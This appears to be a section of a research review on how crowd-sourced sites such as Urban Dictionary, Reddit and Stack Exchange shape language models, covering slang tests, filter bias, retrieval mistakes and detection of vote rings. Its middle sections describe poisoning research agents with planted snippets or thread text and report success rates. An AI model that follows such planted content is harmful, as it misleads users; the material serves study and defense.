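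ChatGPT may well have learned the style from the wiki, but nobody has traced it there, and many other sites carry imitations of SCP stories. The user's earlier messages could also have steered ChatGPT towards the format, since chatbots usually continue in a style the user has begun. Futurism quoted a software engineer who told the man that ChatGPT would write "semi-coherent gibberish" on request.

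This is weaker evidence than the vocabulary entries or even the correlation in the ELI-WHY study. It also doesn't show that ChatGPT had learned to treat the stories as true. A model can write a good SCP report when a conversation leads that way and still answer correctly if asked whether the Foundation exists. Either way, the text can look like an official document, which is a risk to vulnerable users.

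### Slang with and without context

Denitto and Savoldi tested whether models understand queer slang, which includes in-jokes, reclaimed insults and words for identities. They compiled 118 terms from research papers, Wiktionary and community sources, then searched for them in 185,795 Urban Dictionary entries collected in 2024. One of the researchers read every matching sentence.

| Result | Sentences | Share |
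|---|---:|---:|
| Contained at least one of the terms | 3,184 | 100% |
| Used the term in another sense | 1,833 | 57.57% |
| Discarded as harmful or vulgar | 327 | 10.27% |
| Kept for the test | 1,024 | 32.16% |

The search that produced the 1,833 sentences matched only strings of letters, so it returned sentences about the animal for "bear" and the drink for "tea". These sentences aren't errors in the dictionary, but they show how easily uses of a word's common meaning can outnumber uses of a community's own. If this happens on a site devoted to slang, it probably happens more in general web text.

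The researchers asked four models to define the terms, with or without an example sentence. In some prompts, they also said the term was queer slang. For two of the models, they then read 50 definitions from the prompts with the least context and 50 from those with the most.

| Model | What the prompt gave | Correct | Partly correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Term only | 70% | 4% | 26% |
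| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Term, example and mention of queer slang | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Term only | 64% | 8% | 28% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Term, example and mention of queer slang | 90% | 10% | 0% |

Given only the term, the models often gave its everyday meaning. It is harsh to call some of these answers wrong, since someone who asks what "bear" means usually has the animal in mind. Other failures were clearer. Neither model could define "lesbotorium" from the term alone, but both worked it out from the example.

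The prompts that gave the most help added both an example and a mention of queer slang, so the table can't separate their effects. Automatic scores, which compared the definitions with reference definitions, suggest that either addition helped a little. These scores varied much less than the manual judgments, partly because they also penalised correct answers for being wordy or giving a second valid meaning.

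Some models had probably seen the example sentences before. The researchers gave each model a quiz in which it had to pick the original sentence from versions with a few words changed. They estimated that Claude had memorised 57% to 62% of the sentences, Llama 4 Scout 11% to 17%, and Qwen3 32B none. But the models' automatic scores for definitions were about the same. Llama 4 Scout also improved greatly with an example, so memory is unlikely to be the main reason context helped.

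The quiz is good evidence that Claude's training data contained some of these sentences, but they could have come from copies of Urban Dictionary. The quiz doesn't show that Anthropic collected text from the site itself or used the votes.

Some otherwise correct definitions left out who uses a word. For example, they omitted a term's links to African American or Latinx queer communities, or did not mention that outsiders might cause offence by using it. Reference definitions often include this information, which can matter as much as the basic meaning to someone choosing a word.

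### Words that are too new

Context helped less in a study of Chinese slang by Huang, Luo and colleagues (2025), *Can Large Language Models Understand Internet Buzzwords Through User-Generated Content*. They collected 1,127 internet buzzwords and about 31 social media posts using each one. One buzzword was "0 frame startup", a gaming term for a move that needs no preparation, which people now use for doing anything instantly.

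The researchers asked models to define each buzzword, and GPT-4 scored the definitions for accuracy from 1 to 5. GPT-4o averaged 2.05 when given only the word and 2.50 when also given the posts. The researchers' method, which had the model consider the speaker's intention, the grammar and other clues separately before combining its answers, raised the average to 3.04. Models did significantly worse on buzzwords they hadn't seen in training.

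These results are compatible with the better ones for queer slang, because the models here were older, the buzzwords were newer and often abstract, and the marking was different. A current model would probably score higher on the same list because its training data would include more uses of many of the words. But people keep inventing new ones, so a model will always be somewhat behind.

Adding a slang dictionary to a model's training data doesn't always help much. In *A Study of Slang Representation Methods*, Kolla, Ilievski and colleagues (2022) trained several older models on example sentences from Urban Dictionary and a smaller slang dictionary, then tested them on judging sentiment and detecting hate speech and offensive language in tweets. A model first trained on about 873 million tweets did best on all three tasks.

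Kolla and colleagues found that extra training on the dictionaries raised the Twitter model's accuracy on hate speech from 82.4% to 85.6% but made almost no difference on the other tasks. They concluded that the dictionaries helped only the simplest programs, those based on fixed word embeddings, which doesn't quite fit the hate speech result.

The benefit was limited partly because the dictionaries' examples used each slang word at most three or four times. The same word may appear thousands of times on social media, in many kinds of sentence. The researchers also tried adding slang words to the Twitter model's vocabulary so that the tokenizer wouldn't split them, but the model's performance did not improve. As with the counters' usernames, having a token for a word doesn't help unless the model is trained on enough examples of it.

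### Whose language the filters remove

A developer could leave Urban Dictionary out, as IBM did with Watson. There is a reasonable case for this, since the site contains many opinions and offensive definitions, and Kolla and colleagues' results suggest that a model can learn much of the same slang from social media.

The loss would be greater for communities that appear in few other texts. Denitto and Savoldi used a community website, Lexicon Library.LGBT, for 26 of their terms. The site had closed by the end of July 2026 and survives only in the Internet Archive. Urban Dictionary is a poor substitute for a carefully written lexicon, but it is still online and much larger.

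Filtering out individual passages would keep more of the text, but a simple list of forbidden words would work badly. In Denitto and Savoldi's sample, removing every sentence that contains one of their 118 terms would catch the 327 sentences they considered harmful or vulgar, but it would also remove 1,024 acceptable sentences of queer slang and all the sentences about animals and drinks. A typical list of swear words would probably do better, because the researchers had already left vulgar words off their list. It could still remove ordinary uses of words such as "queer" if it included them as insults.

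A classifier that considers the whole sentence should make fewer mistakes, but it can have the same bias. Denitto and Savoldi cite earlier research in which language models were more likely to flag queer terms as hateful. If a developer uses such a model to clean a corpus, the queer community loses more of its text than others do. A model trained on that corpus then has fewer friendly or neutral uses of these terms to learn from.

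Even a filter that seems only moderately biased can have a large effect. Suppose a community writes 1% of the text a developer collects. If the filter keeps 40% of everyone else's text but only 20% of the community's, its share falls to about 0.5%. Two more filters with the same bias would cut it to about 0.13%.

Some of these decisions are difficult even for a person. A reclaimed insult may be affectionate from a member of the group and hostile from anyone else, and Urban Dictionary doesn't reliably show who wrote a sentence. Denitto and Savoldi removed the cases they couldn't decide, which was sensible for a test set. A developer who did the same with a large corpus would remove friendly uses as well as hostile ones, without knowing how many of each.

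Developers could at least measure the loss by comparing how often a community's words appear before and after each filter. They would need people who know the slang to check a sample, because a count of "bear" alone would mostly measure the filter's effect on text about animals.

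## What happens when an assistant looks these sites up instead of remembering them?

If an assistant searches the web before answering, a single post can change what it tells a user, even if no model has trained on that post. Several well-known mistakes that people blame on training data probably happened this way.

### Why one page can be enough

In retrieval, a search engine usually finds the pages, and the model may see only short extracts, called snippets. A planted post has an effect only if the search engine returns it and the model uses it. One copy can be enough, whereas in the pretraining experiments it took 250 documents just to make a model produce gibberish after a secret phrase.

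A new post could affect answers within hours, depending on how quickly the search engine indexes it. If a moderator deletes the post or better pages outrank it, later answers should stop using it, though a deleted post may stay in the index for a while.

A tester can check whether a false claim came from training or from search by asking the same model the same question with search turned off. If the claim disappears, it probably came from a page the system had looked up.

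### Glue, Glorbo and a steakhouse

In May 2024, Google's AI Overviews, the model-written summaries above its search results, suggested adding "about 1/8 cup of non-toxic glue" to pizza sauce to stop the cheese sliding off. A user posted a screenshot on 22 May, and Digital Trends identified the source as an 11-year-old Reddit comment that was clearly a joke. The Daily Dot's *Google’s news AI search pulls answers from decade-old Reddit troll post* quoted the comment's author, who had added that glue would give the pizza "a little unique flavor".

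When Google's AI Overviews told users to put glue on pizza, the advice much more likely came from retrieval than from training, because AI Overviews summarise web pages and one old Reddit joke would probably have taught a model nothing. Slashdot's *Google AI Search is Telling Users To Put Glue On Pizza* attributed the advice to training on Reddit posts, and Popular Science's *Google’s AI Overview tells you to eat glue. (Don’t.)* reported that others did too. The joke was about a decade older than AI Overviews, so it wasn't an attack on them.

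On 12 June, *The ‘Google bombing’ 2000s trend is back* (Roytburg, 2024) still described the advice as a persistent recommendation. By then, Google could also have been finding it in news stories about the mistake.

In July 2023, World of Warcraft players on Reddit pretended to be excited about a made-up new feature called "Glorbo", hoping that an automated news site would report it. Z League, which publishes AI-written articles, did. According to Checkpoint Gaming (2023), its article quoted a user's wish that "major bot operated news websites" would cover the story.

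Z League added "Satire" to the title after people noticed, and then removed the article. It soon published another that paraphrased the Reddit discussion of Glorbo, as SlashGear's *AI Just Got Pranked Into A Mistake No Human Would've Fallen For* reported. Schneier on Security's *Fooling an AI Article Writer* (2023) noted that the site's listed authors were all fake. The case shows that a program can turn a forum joke into a news article with little or no human checking. It doesn't show that any chatbot later repeated the story, but the article gave search engines and crawlers a second page about Glorbo to find.

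Later in 2024, Londoners on Reddit began praising Angus Steakhouse, a chain that many of them consider a tourist trap. They hoped that Google's AI would recommend it and keep visitors away from restaurants they liked. Android Authority traced the campaign to a complaint on r/London about influencers crowding a sandwich shop at Borough Market. Harding's *Annoyed Redditors tanking Google Search results illustrates perils of AI scrapers* reported that the posts were appearing in ordinary Google results but apparently not in AI Overviews. The coverage at the time showed only that Reddit users had tried to fool an AI, although people often cite the case as one where they succeeded.

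### How often assistants cite these sites

In *Answer Bubbles*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) sent several search systems 11,000 questions that people had typed into Google. The table shows the share of questions for which each system linked to or cited a site. "GPT with search" is GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, using OpenAI's web search tool.

| Site | Ordinary Google results | AI Overviews | GPT with search |
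|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Wikipedia | 81% | 28% | 49% |
| Reddit | 42% | 7% | Almost never |
| Quora | 24% | 8% | Almost never |

Google produced an overview for only 57.8% of the questions, which may partly explain the lower figures in that column. GPT with search took 0.1% of its citations from social platforms. The questions were mostly factual ones collected around 2018, which gave Wikipedia an advantage it wouldn't have on questions such as which vacuum cleaner to buy.

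Other audits counted each site's share of all citations. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), which covered 7,583 overviews, Wikipedia received 4.39% of citations, second to YouTube with 5.49%. Reddit wasn't among the top five, so its share was at most 2.8%.

Reddit was cited more often on questions that people often discuss in forums. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) studied agents that run many searches and write a long report with citations. They asked 176 questions on subjects such as local restaurants, dating apps and cancelling a subscription. Gemini Deep Research gave 12.1% of its citations to eight platforms with user-written content, including Reddit, YouTube, Wikipedia and Quora, with about 7% going to Reddit alone. OpenAI's Deep Research gave the same platforms only three of its 748 citations, or 0.4%.

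*What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) counted 396,188 citations and separated those to brands' own websites from the rest. Reddit received 13% of Gemini's citations, while 64% of ChatGPT's went to brands' own websites. Reddit's share therefore ranged from under 3% to 13% within Google's products alone, depending on the product and the questions, so a single figure for how often "AI" cites Reddit isn't very useful.

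Marketing firms tend to report higher numbers. Zhang and colleagues cite an industry analysis of more than 4 billion citations in which Reddit ranked first across ChatGPT, AI Overviews and Perplexity. That ranking doesn't match the academic audits of AI Overviews, though it may be true of the questions the firm tracked. None of these audits appears to have reported a share for Urban Dictionary.

A citation also doesn't show how much of the answer came from the page. Huang and colleagues broke the summaries into single statements and estimated how well each cited page supported them. In AI Overviews, Reddit pages scored 22.1 percentage points below the average for the pages cited alongside them, while Wikipedia scored 5.4 points above. Part of Reddit's gap may come from the method, which took the best-matching passage from each page and so favoured long pages.

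Readers seldom check the sources. Huang and colleagues cite a Pew Research Center study in which people clicked a source inside Google's AI summary on only 1% of visits. Hardly anyone opens the glue thread, though someone who did would probably recognise the joke.

### What a few planted words can do

Zhang and colleagues also tested planted text without posting any of it online. They intercepted the search results of three open-source research agents and extended the snippet from one user-written page with about 13 words promoting something imaginary. For each subject, they chose a page that the agent's searches often returned.

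| | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Search returned the altered page | 60.6% | 76.2% | 57.4% |
| Report named the imaginary thing | 30.7% | 37.1% | 21.7% |
| Report named it, when the page was returned | 50.6% | 48.6% | 37.8% |

One altered page could affect the answers to many differently worded questions because the searches kept returning the same pages. OmniThink, for example, retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions in a group about comparing products.

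The agents were also vulnerable when they received whole Reddit threads rather than snippets. The researchers added about 130 words to each of three threads, which made up less than 4% of the text the agents retrieved. When a search returned at least one of these threads, the reports named the imaginary thing 30% to 53% of the time.

Two of the agents also recommended an imaginary brunch place far more often than an imaginary cryptocurrency. In a separate test with 460 questions about medical supplements, Co-STORM's reports named a nonexistent supplement in 46 cases (10%).

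These rates probably overstate what would happen on the live web. The experiment assumed that moderators would leave the text up and the search engine would include it in the snippet. The agents wrote their reports with GPT-4o-mini, which is much weaker than current models and may be easier to fool. The researchers couldn't test OpenAI's or Google's agents without planting false text on real sites, so nobody knows the rate for those agents.

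### Do models pay attention to votes?

There is little evidence on votes, and it is mixed. *Hate Personified* (2024) found that made-up voting percentages in a prompt could change whether a model labelled a post as hate speech. *Do LLM-Driven Agents Exhibit Engagement Mechanisms?* (2026) found that model-driven users in a simulated social network engaged more with popular posts, though how much depended on the other conditions.

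*Bias Cascade* (2026) found that a comment's starting score did not affect how simulated readers voted. Twelve of them saw a comment about library hours that started with a score of −1, 0 or +1, and all 12 upvoted it every time, giving final scores of 11, 12 and 13. They did so even though the model had information that an early upvote should attract more upvotes, as it did in Muchnik and colleagues' experiment with real people.

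None of these experiments put a vote count next to a retrieved answer and asked an assistant to rely on it, so an assistant might treat a comment with 500 upvotes like one with 5. Votes could still affect the assistant's answer by moving a comment up the page, because text near the top of a thread is more likely to reach the model, according to Zhang and colleagues.

Studies of follower counts, a similar sign of popularity, have conflicting results. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 models two contradictory claims about an imaginary person or thing, each from a different source. The models tended to believe the social media account with more followers. But *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) found that some models preferred news sources with fewer followers. The tasks may explain the difference, because Khan and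 colleagues asked about the quality of journalism rather than which claim was correct.

### Do they pay attention to the name of the site?

Source names have a clearer effect. Most of the models that Schuster and colleagues tested preferred facts from governments and newspapers to those from named individuals or social media users. But when the researchers showed the social media user's version twice under the same username, all the models favoured it over the government's version. When they showed it once with two usernames attached, the models still favoured the government's version.

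The models were therefore responding to repeated text more than to the number of people behind it. If the same is true of assistants, copying a claim into several comments could sway them more than collecting upvotes for one comment. Telling the models that repetition shouldn't influence them helped, but usually not enough. Extra training, tried on only one small model, worked better and reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79%.

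*Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models as agents that searched the web for products, hotels and research papers. It compared results that met the same requirements and appeared at the same position in the list. In all three areas, every model chose Reddit results less often than results from an average site. The table shows the size of the difference.

| Search for | Smallest gap among the models | Largest gap |
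|---|---:|---:|
| Products | 13 points | 37 points |
| Hotels | 24 points | 51 points |
| Research papers | 21 points | 38 points |

This is consistent with Reddit's high citation share in some audits. A person who asks for a hotel wants a page where they can book one, so skipping a discussion thread is often sensible. The same models might rely on Reddit when a user asks what guests thought of the hotel.

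However, a site's name also affected the models' choices, apart from the content. Song and colleagues took pairs of equally suitable results, one from a site the model preferred and one from a site it avoided, and swapped the source labels. For products, the models chose the same text 19 to 65 percentage points more often when it carried the preferred site's label. The effect was smaller for hotels and papers.

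These preferences may come partly from training on preference pairs. The researchers invented online shops and trained three small models on pairs in which one shop had the better product 80% of the time. Afterwards, the models chose that shop 70% to 75% of the time even when the two products were equally good. In the same way, a model could learn to favour a question-and-answer site because the site's answers were often the preferred ones in training, and then favour a bad answer from that site.

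### Posts written for chatbots, and the response

Koebler reported that the moderators of r/biohackers, who said peptide companies were spamming the subreddit to influence chatbots, have since banned new posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy. The ban also stops honest users from starting discussions on these topics and could leave assistants relying on older threads. Zhang and colleagues report that several other communities changed their moderation after an early version of the paper drew attention to the problem.

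Paying for such posts is common enough that marketers argue about it. Manic (2026), in *Buying Reddit To Win AI Citations Is The New Link Farm*, wrote that the practice works but won't for long, and compared it to the paid links that Google eventually penalised. There is good evidence that companies try this, but much less on how often it succeeds, and most of the success stories come from people who sell the service.

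*Reddit's AI is hunting brands* (Vivek, 2026) reports that Reddit now uses language models to look for planted conversations about brands. Reddit may also ask an account's owner to prove that a person is behind it, but Novaknown notes that Reddit does this only when it already suspects a bot.

It is harder to tell what AI companies have changed. OpenAI's Deep Research may cite so few user-written pages because OpenAI wanted to avoid manipulation, but its search tool or its rules for listing sources could also explain it. None of the audits covered here compared the same system before and after a known change.

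Blocking user-written sites would stop this kind of planted text, except on sites missing from the block list. When Zhang and colleagues tried this with Co-STORM, the average quality score of its reports, assigned by another model on a five-point scale, fell only from 4.30 to 4.26. The researchers caution that such scores mostly reflect how well a report is written, so they could fail to reflect the loss of first-hand advice. That loss would be greatest where people rely most on one another's experience. Of the 11 subjects in the study, cancelling a Comcast service had the most user-written pages that repeatedly appeared in searches.

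## How well can coordinated voting and invented entries be detected?

Detection programs can pick out groups of accounts that deserve a closer look, but no published test shows how many false votes they miss on a crowd-voted site, or how many honest users they flag by mistake. The most useful evidence is the record of who cast each vote, which most sites don't publish. A model developer usually has only totals and dates, and several detection methods can't work with those alone.

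Invented entries need different checks. Researchers have proposed several for training text, but have tested few of them.

### What a site can see and a developer can't

A site's staff can see which account cast each vote, when, and from what network address. Twenty upvotes from accounts that share an address look very different from twenty upvotes from strangers. Either set adds 20 to the score, so a developer who has only the score can't tell them apart.

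Stack Exchange publishes more data than most sites. Its Data Explorer is a public copy of its databases that leaves out email addresses and voting behaviour, according to Stack Overflow's *Learn more about your site with the SE Data Explorer* (2016). It also releases a downloadable snapshot, called the data dump, every quarter. According to an answer in *Stack Overflow database model*, a thread on the network's discussion site, the public data anonymises votes. The dump has one row for each vote, and a sample row in *What is upvotes of users in database schema documentation* gives the post, the type of vote and the date, with the time set to midnight and no voter.

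| Information | Site staff | Public dump |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote each question and answer, and when | Yes | Yes |
| Which answer the asker accepted | Yes | Yes |
| The day of each vote | Yes | Yes |
| The exact time of each vote | Yes | No |
| Who cast each vote | Yes | No |
| Which votes the site later cancelled | Yes | No |

Cancelled votes appear on each user's public reputation page, but someone has to collect those pages one user at a time. The dump also has gaps. Stack Exchange's *Questions tagged data-dump* lists a complaint that it omits posts by deleted users, even where the answers are still on the site.

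Developers can't freely train on recent dumps either. In July 2024, Stack Exchange began requiring anyone who downloads a dump to agree not to use it to train a large language model, according to heise's *Stack Exchange restricts data access for generative AI*. The previous release, in April 2024, had a largely unrestricted licence.

Urban Dictionary sells data that includes vote totals and a live feed of votes. The feed would show when votes arrived but not necessarily who cast them. Reddit publicly shows a post's author, time and score, but not who voted on it. Reddit's contracts with Google and OpenAI aren't public, so it is unclear whether those companies receive more.

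### Groups that answer one another

Mazloomzadeh and colleagues, who catalogued six kinds of reputation fraud on Stack Overflow, also wrote two detection programs that need only public data. Since they couldn't see who voted for whom, they looked for accounts that kept answering one another's questions, on the assumption that members of a voting ring often do this too. The program works in four steps:

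1. Find every pair of users who have each answered at least one of the other's questions. In the September 2018 data, this gave 21,072 users and 50,331 answers.
2. Draw a graph in which each user is a point and each answer is a link between the asker and the answerer.
3. Split the graph into communities that have many links inside them and few to the outside.
4. Flag a community if it has no links to anyone outside it and also shows another warning sign, such as very fast answers.

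For the third step, the researchers used a standard method called the Louvain algorithm. It starts with every user alone and moves users between groups for as long as this raises a number called modularity. Each pair of users in the same group contributes to modularity in proportion to:

actual links − (links of user 1 × links of user 2) / (2 × all links in the graph)

The term after the minus sign is the number of links the pair would have by chance. In a graph of this size, two users with 10 links each are expected to have about 0.001 links between them. If they have nine, putting them in the same group raises modularity a great deal.

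The researchers then looked up the flagged users' reputation pages to see whether Stack Overflow had ever cancelled votes they had received.

| Warning sign in the isolated group | Groups | Users checked | Had votes cancelled |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| At least 8 answers, all within 24 hours | 37 | 111 | 73% |
| At least 10 answers, all accepted | 29 | 64 | 69% |
| Very similar text in questions and in answers | 6 | 16 | 62% |
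| Very similar code in questions and in answers | 7 | 28 | 54% |
| Very similar code in questions | 39 | 99 | 46% |
| Very similar text in questions | 33 | 81 | 41% |

Similar questions were a poor sign on their own, perhaps because students on the same course often ask about the same exercise.

The other program looks for sudden jumps in reputation, which might reveal people who cheat without belonging to a closed group. It compares each user's gain between two snapshots with the average gain among active users, which was about 15 points. The loosest threshold flagged 20,566 users who had gained more than 29 times the average, or roughly 435 points, and 61% of those checked had had votes cancelled. The strictest threshold, about 2,000 points, flagged 1,858 users, and 87% of those checked had had votes cancelled.

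The two programs found different people. None of the users checked for one had also been flagged by the other.

### Why these percentages aren't accuracy rates

Mazloomzadeh and colleagues report that Stack Overflow had removed reputation from around 60% to 80% of the users their programs flagged as suspicious. Losing reputation because a vote was cancelled doesn't prove that a user cheated, so the programs' accuracy could differ from this range.

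Stack Overflow shows one of two notices when it cancels votes on a user's posts. "User was removed" means that someone who voted for the posts no longer has an account, and that person may have asked to leave. "Voting corrected" means that one person voted on many of the user's posts in a short time. According to the site's help page, this can happen when someone finds a great answer and then upvotes the author's other posts.

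Popular users receive votes from more people, so they are more likely to see both notices. This is a serious problem for the jump program, which selects people who gain votes quickly. Among the users it flagged, those who had lost votes had 19,190 reputation points on average and had lost only 147, or less than 1%. Many were probably just prolific experts. In the closed groups, the average loss was 260 of 5,501 points, or nearly 5%, which looks more suspicious.

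The researchers' comparison with a simpler method is inconclusive. They found cancelled votes for only 7% of 100 users whose reputation had risen by more than the average. But they checked about three months of those users' histories, compared with the flagged users' entire histories, and a longer history gives more chances to find a cancelled vote.

The study may also overcount false alarms, because it treats any flagged user with no cancelled votes as one, even though that user might belong to a ring that Stack Overflow never noticed. When Stack Overflow bans someone, it deletes the account and its posts from the database, so the worst offenders are missing from the data. Measuring the actual false-positive rate, the share of honest users whom a program flags, would require a set of users known to be honest.

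The share of cheats that the programs missed is just as unclear. The researchers reported that the fast-answer rule had a recall of 89%. Recall normally means the share of all cheats that a method finds, but the researchers could not check millions of accounts, so they compared the flagged users with a sample of unflagged ones. Their published percentages imply that this sample had about 80 users, around 10 of whom had also had votes cancelled.

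If the same proportion held for the other 20,961 users in the graph, about 2,600 of them would have had votes cancelled. The rule flagged 81, so it would have found about 3% of such users rather than 89%. This calculation is rough, and many of the 2,600 would be innocent, but it shows how much the reported recall depends on the size of the comparison sample.

The timing of the cancellations is better evidence that the closed groups were often real rings. Under the fast-answer rule, 30 of the 37 groups had at least one member with cancelled votes. In 80% of those 30, Stack Overflow cancelled some of the votes while the group was active, and in 87% it had done so within 30 days of the group's last answer. If the cancellations were unrelated to the groups, more would probably have come at other times.

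The graph would not show a voting ring whose members never answer one another's questions, or a brigade that only votes.

### Look for a distorted result, then for accounts that recur

A site that can see who cast each vote has more ways to detect coordinated voting. *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse* (Guo, Hu and Zhang, 2026) examines the ratings first and the accounts afterwards, because each member of a ring can behave quite normally, but the ring can't change an item's rating without changing the ratings as a whole.

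The method first measures how much a batch of ratings differs from the item's usual pattern. For star ratings, it uses the Wasserstein-1 distance, which is the average number of stars the ratings would have to move to match that pattern. One way to calculate it is to compare the cumulative shares. Suppose an item has the following usual pattern, and a new batch of 30 reviews contains many more five-star ratings.

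| | 1 star | Up to 2 stars | Up to 3 stars | Up to 4 stars |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Usual share | 10% | 20% | 40% | 70% |
| New batch | 10% | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| Difference | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The differences add up to a distance of 0.4. But a batch of only 30 honest reviews would hardly ever match the usual pattern exactly. In this example, chance alone produces an average distance of about 0.24. Guo and colleagues subtract that amount, leaving a distortion of about 0.16:

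distortion = distance from the usual pattern − distance expected by chance

The subtraction makes honest batches average out to zero, as long as the usual pattern is correct and hasn't changed. Otherwise, busy accounts would build up high scores just by taking part in many batches.

The method then scores each account by multiplying the number of ratings it gave in each batch by that batch's distortion, and adding the results across all batches. An honest reviewer in the example also gets 0.16, but should take part in about as many batches with negative distortion as with positive. A ring's accounts repeatedly take part in distorted batches, so their scores should grow.

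### What the Amazon test found

Guo and colleagues tested the method on old Amazon reviews, mainly of home and kitchen products. In each of 30 runs, they sampled 2,000 products with at least 300 reviews. They used each product's first 120 reviews to estimate its usual pattern. Then they took a later batch of 30 reviews, changed six of the lower ratings to five stars, and assigned those six to imaginary accounts.

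The measure of success was AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen planted account scores higher than a randomly chosen comparison account. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

In the fairest test, each planted account rated eight products and was paired with an invented honest account that had the same products, dates and positions in the list. The honest account's batches kept their original ratings. Both accounts were equally active, so the method could not use activity to tell them apart. It achieved an AUC of 0.744, and 0.794 for electronics.

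The researchers also varied how many products each planted account rated, this time comparing the accounts with real reviewers from the same batches.

| Products rated by each planted account | AUC, distortion score | AUC, counting ratings |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.498 |
| 2 | 0.562 | 0.998 |
| 4 | 0.626 | 1.000 |
| 8 | 0.706 | 1.000 |
| 16 | 0.797 | 1.000 |

The distortion score can't identify an account that takes part only once, and it works better the more often an account takes part. Counting each account's ratings worked far better in this test, because real reviewers seldom rated more than one of the sampled products. In a ranking of about 1.68 million real accounts and the planted ones, an investigator would have had to check 5,144 accounts to find half of the planted ones using the distortion score, but only 907 using rating counts.

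That comparison is a little unfair to the method, since a careful ring could keep its accounts no more active than everyone else's. The median planted account had a higher distortion score than 92.6% of real accounts with exactly eight ratings, a comparison in which counting ratings is useless. In a test that mixed two kinds of manipulation, looking for accounts that repeatedly rated the same products, an older method, achieved an AUC of 0.750, and adding the distortion score raised it to 0.874.

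Honest change over time is a bigger difficulty. A product can get worse or attract different buyers, and this can cause more distortion than a small attack. In later batches that the researchers hadn't altered, the average distortion was about 0.10, while planting six five-star ratings in a batch added only 0.076 on average.

False ratings can make a batch look more normal. If recent reviews have been worse than usual, a few extra five-star ratings bring the batch closer to its old pattern. Among products with plenty of lower ratings to replace, planting three false ratings per batch gave an AUC of 0.182, which means the planted accounts usually scored lower than their honest twins. Planting six gave an AUC of 0.514. The method worked well only with nine, which gave 0.838.

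### From stars to upvotes

The method would probably work less well on a crowd-voted site, though nobody appears to have tried it on one. Star ratings have five levels, so manipulation can change their spread without changing the average. Guo and colleagues tested this by raising some ratings and lowering others by the same amount, and achieved an AUC of 0.909 with the same distance measure. Upvotes and downvotes have only two levels, so once the share of upvotes is known, there is no further pattern to examine.

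Most entries also have too few votes for reliable detection. If a definition normally gets 80% upvotes, chance alone will move the share in a batch of ten votes by about 10 percentage points on average. Even ten upvotes in a row would leave a distortion of only 0.10. In the Amazon test, cutting each product's history from 120 reviews to 60 lowered the AUC from 0.744 to 0.618. Most Stack Exchange answers never get even ten votes.

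A developer could calculate the distortion for popular Stack Exchange answers because the data dump includes each vote's date. But the developer could not tell which accounts were involved, because the dump doesn't include voters' identities.

### Agreement between opposing camps

A site can change how it counts votes so that one group can't decide the result alone, instead of looking for cheats. Community Notes does this on X (formerly Twitter). Volunteers write notes that correct or explain posts, other volunteers rate the notes, and X publishes a note if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

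The ratings are "helpful" (1), "somewhat helpful" (0.5) and "not helpful" (0). According to Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, the program models each rating as:

predicted rating = general level + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's leaning × note's leaning)

Leanings are positive for one camp and negative for the other. The product of a rater's leaning and a note's leaning raises the predicted rating when the two lean the same way and lowers it when they lean in opposite directions. The program works without camp labels, finding the values that best fit all the ratings. It penalises large helpfulness values more heavily than large leanings, so it tends to attribute one-sided support to leaning.

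Suppose the general level is 0.17, and a note has a helpfulness of 0.1 and a leaning of 0.6. A rater of average leniency with a leaning of 0.8 has a predicted rating of 0.17 + 0.1 + 0.48 = 0.75. For a rater with a leaning of −0.8, the prediction is −0.21. Hundreds of raters from the note's own side may rate it "helpful", but its helpfulness remains 0.1. X's basic rule is to publish a note only if its helpfulness is above 0.4 and its leaning is between −0.5 and 0.5.

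The program also discards the ratings of anyone who agrees with the final decisions less than two-thirds of the time.

Truong and colleagues tested X's published code on simulated ratings, because nobody knows how helpful real notes truly are or what their raters intend. Each simulation had 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters. Some raters dishonestly marked down helpful notes that leaned towards one camp and rated everything else normally.

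When about 20% of raters did this, the program suppressed all the helpful notes they targeted. It published about 1% of the targeted side's notes, down from about 20%, while notes from the other side were unaffected. When honest raters were strongly divided and also preferred to rate notes from a particular camp, as few as 5% of raters doing this could suppress 90% of the targeted notes.

Dishonest raters who attacked helpful notes from both sides needed an even smaller share, about 12%. Below that level, the rule for discarding unreliable raters removed most of them. Above it, they changed so many decisions that their ratings began to match the outcomes, so the rule no longer caught them.

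The study spread its simulated dishonest raters at random across the notes, which had about 92 ratings each on average, so these percentages don't show how many people it would take to attack one note. A brigade could gather on a single note, and 20% of 92 is only about 18 people. The study didn't test that kind of attack. It also simulated only attempts to suppress good notes, so it doesn't show how many people it would take to get a false one published, which is the greater worry with invented entries.

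Requiring agreement between camps can keep helpful notes from being published even when every rater is honest. In most of the simulations with only honest raters, the program failed to publish over 40% of the helpful notes. On X itself, only 8.3% of notes submitted between January 2021 and January 2025 reached "helpful" status, after an average of 26 hours. Most entries on a site like Urban Dictionary would probably never get enough votes to qualify.

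A developer also needs to know how each person voted. X publishes this for Community Notes, and the June 2025 release contained about 133 million ratings from 1.15 million raters. Stack Exchange's data dump leaves it out, so a developer can't apply the method there. Even if a developer had this data for a dictionary site, the camps might be age groups or fans of different musicians, and a joke that they all enjoy would score well.

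### Programs that look for hoaxes

None of these methods would catch an invented entry that nobody has voted for dishonestly. To detect hoaxes on wikis, researchers usually train a classifier on known hoaxes and genuine articles, using features such as length, links and the age of the author's account. Vandalism classifiers are trained in much the same way on single edits, with edits that volunteers have reversed as examples of bad ones.

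This can work better than reading alone. Kumar and colleagues' program, for instance, found Wikipedia hoaxes that editors had missed.

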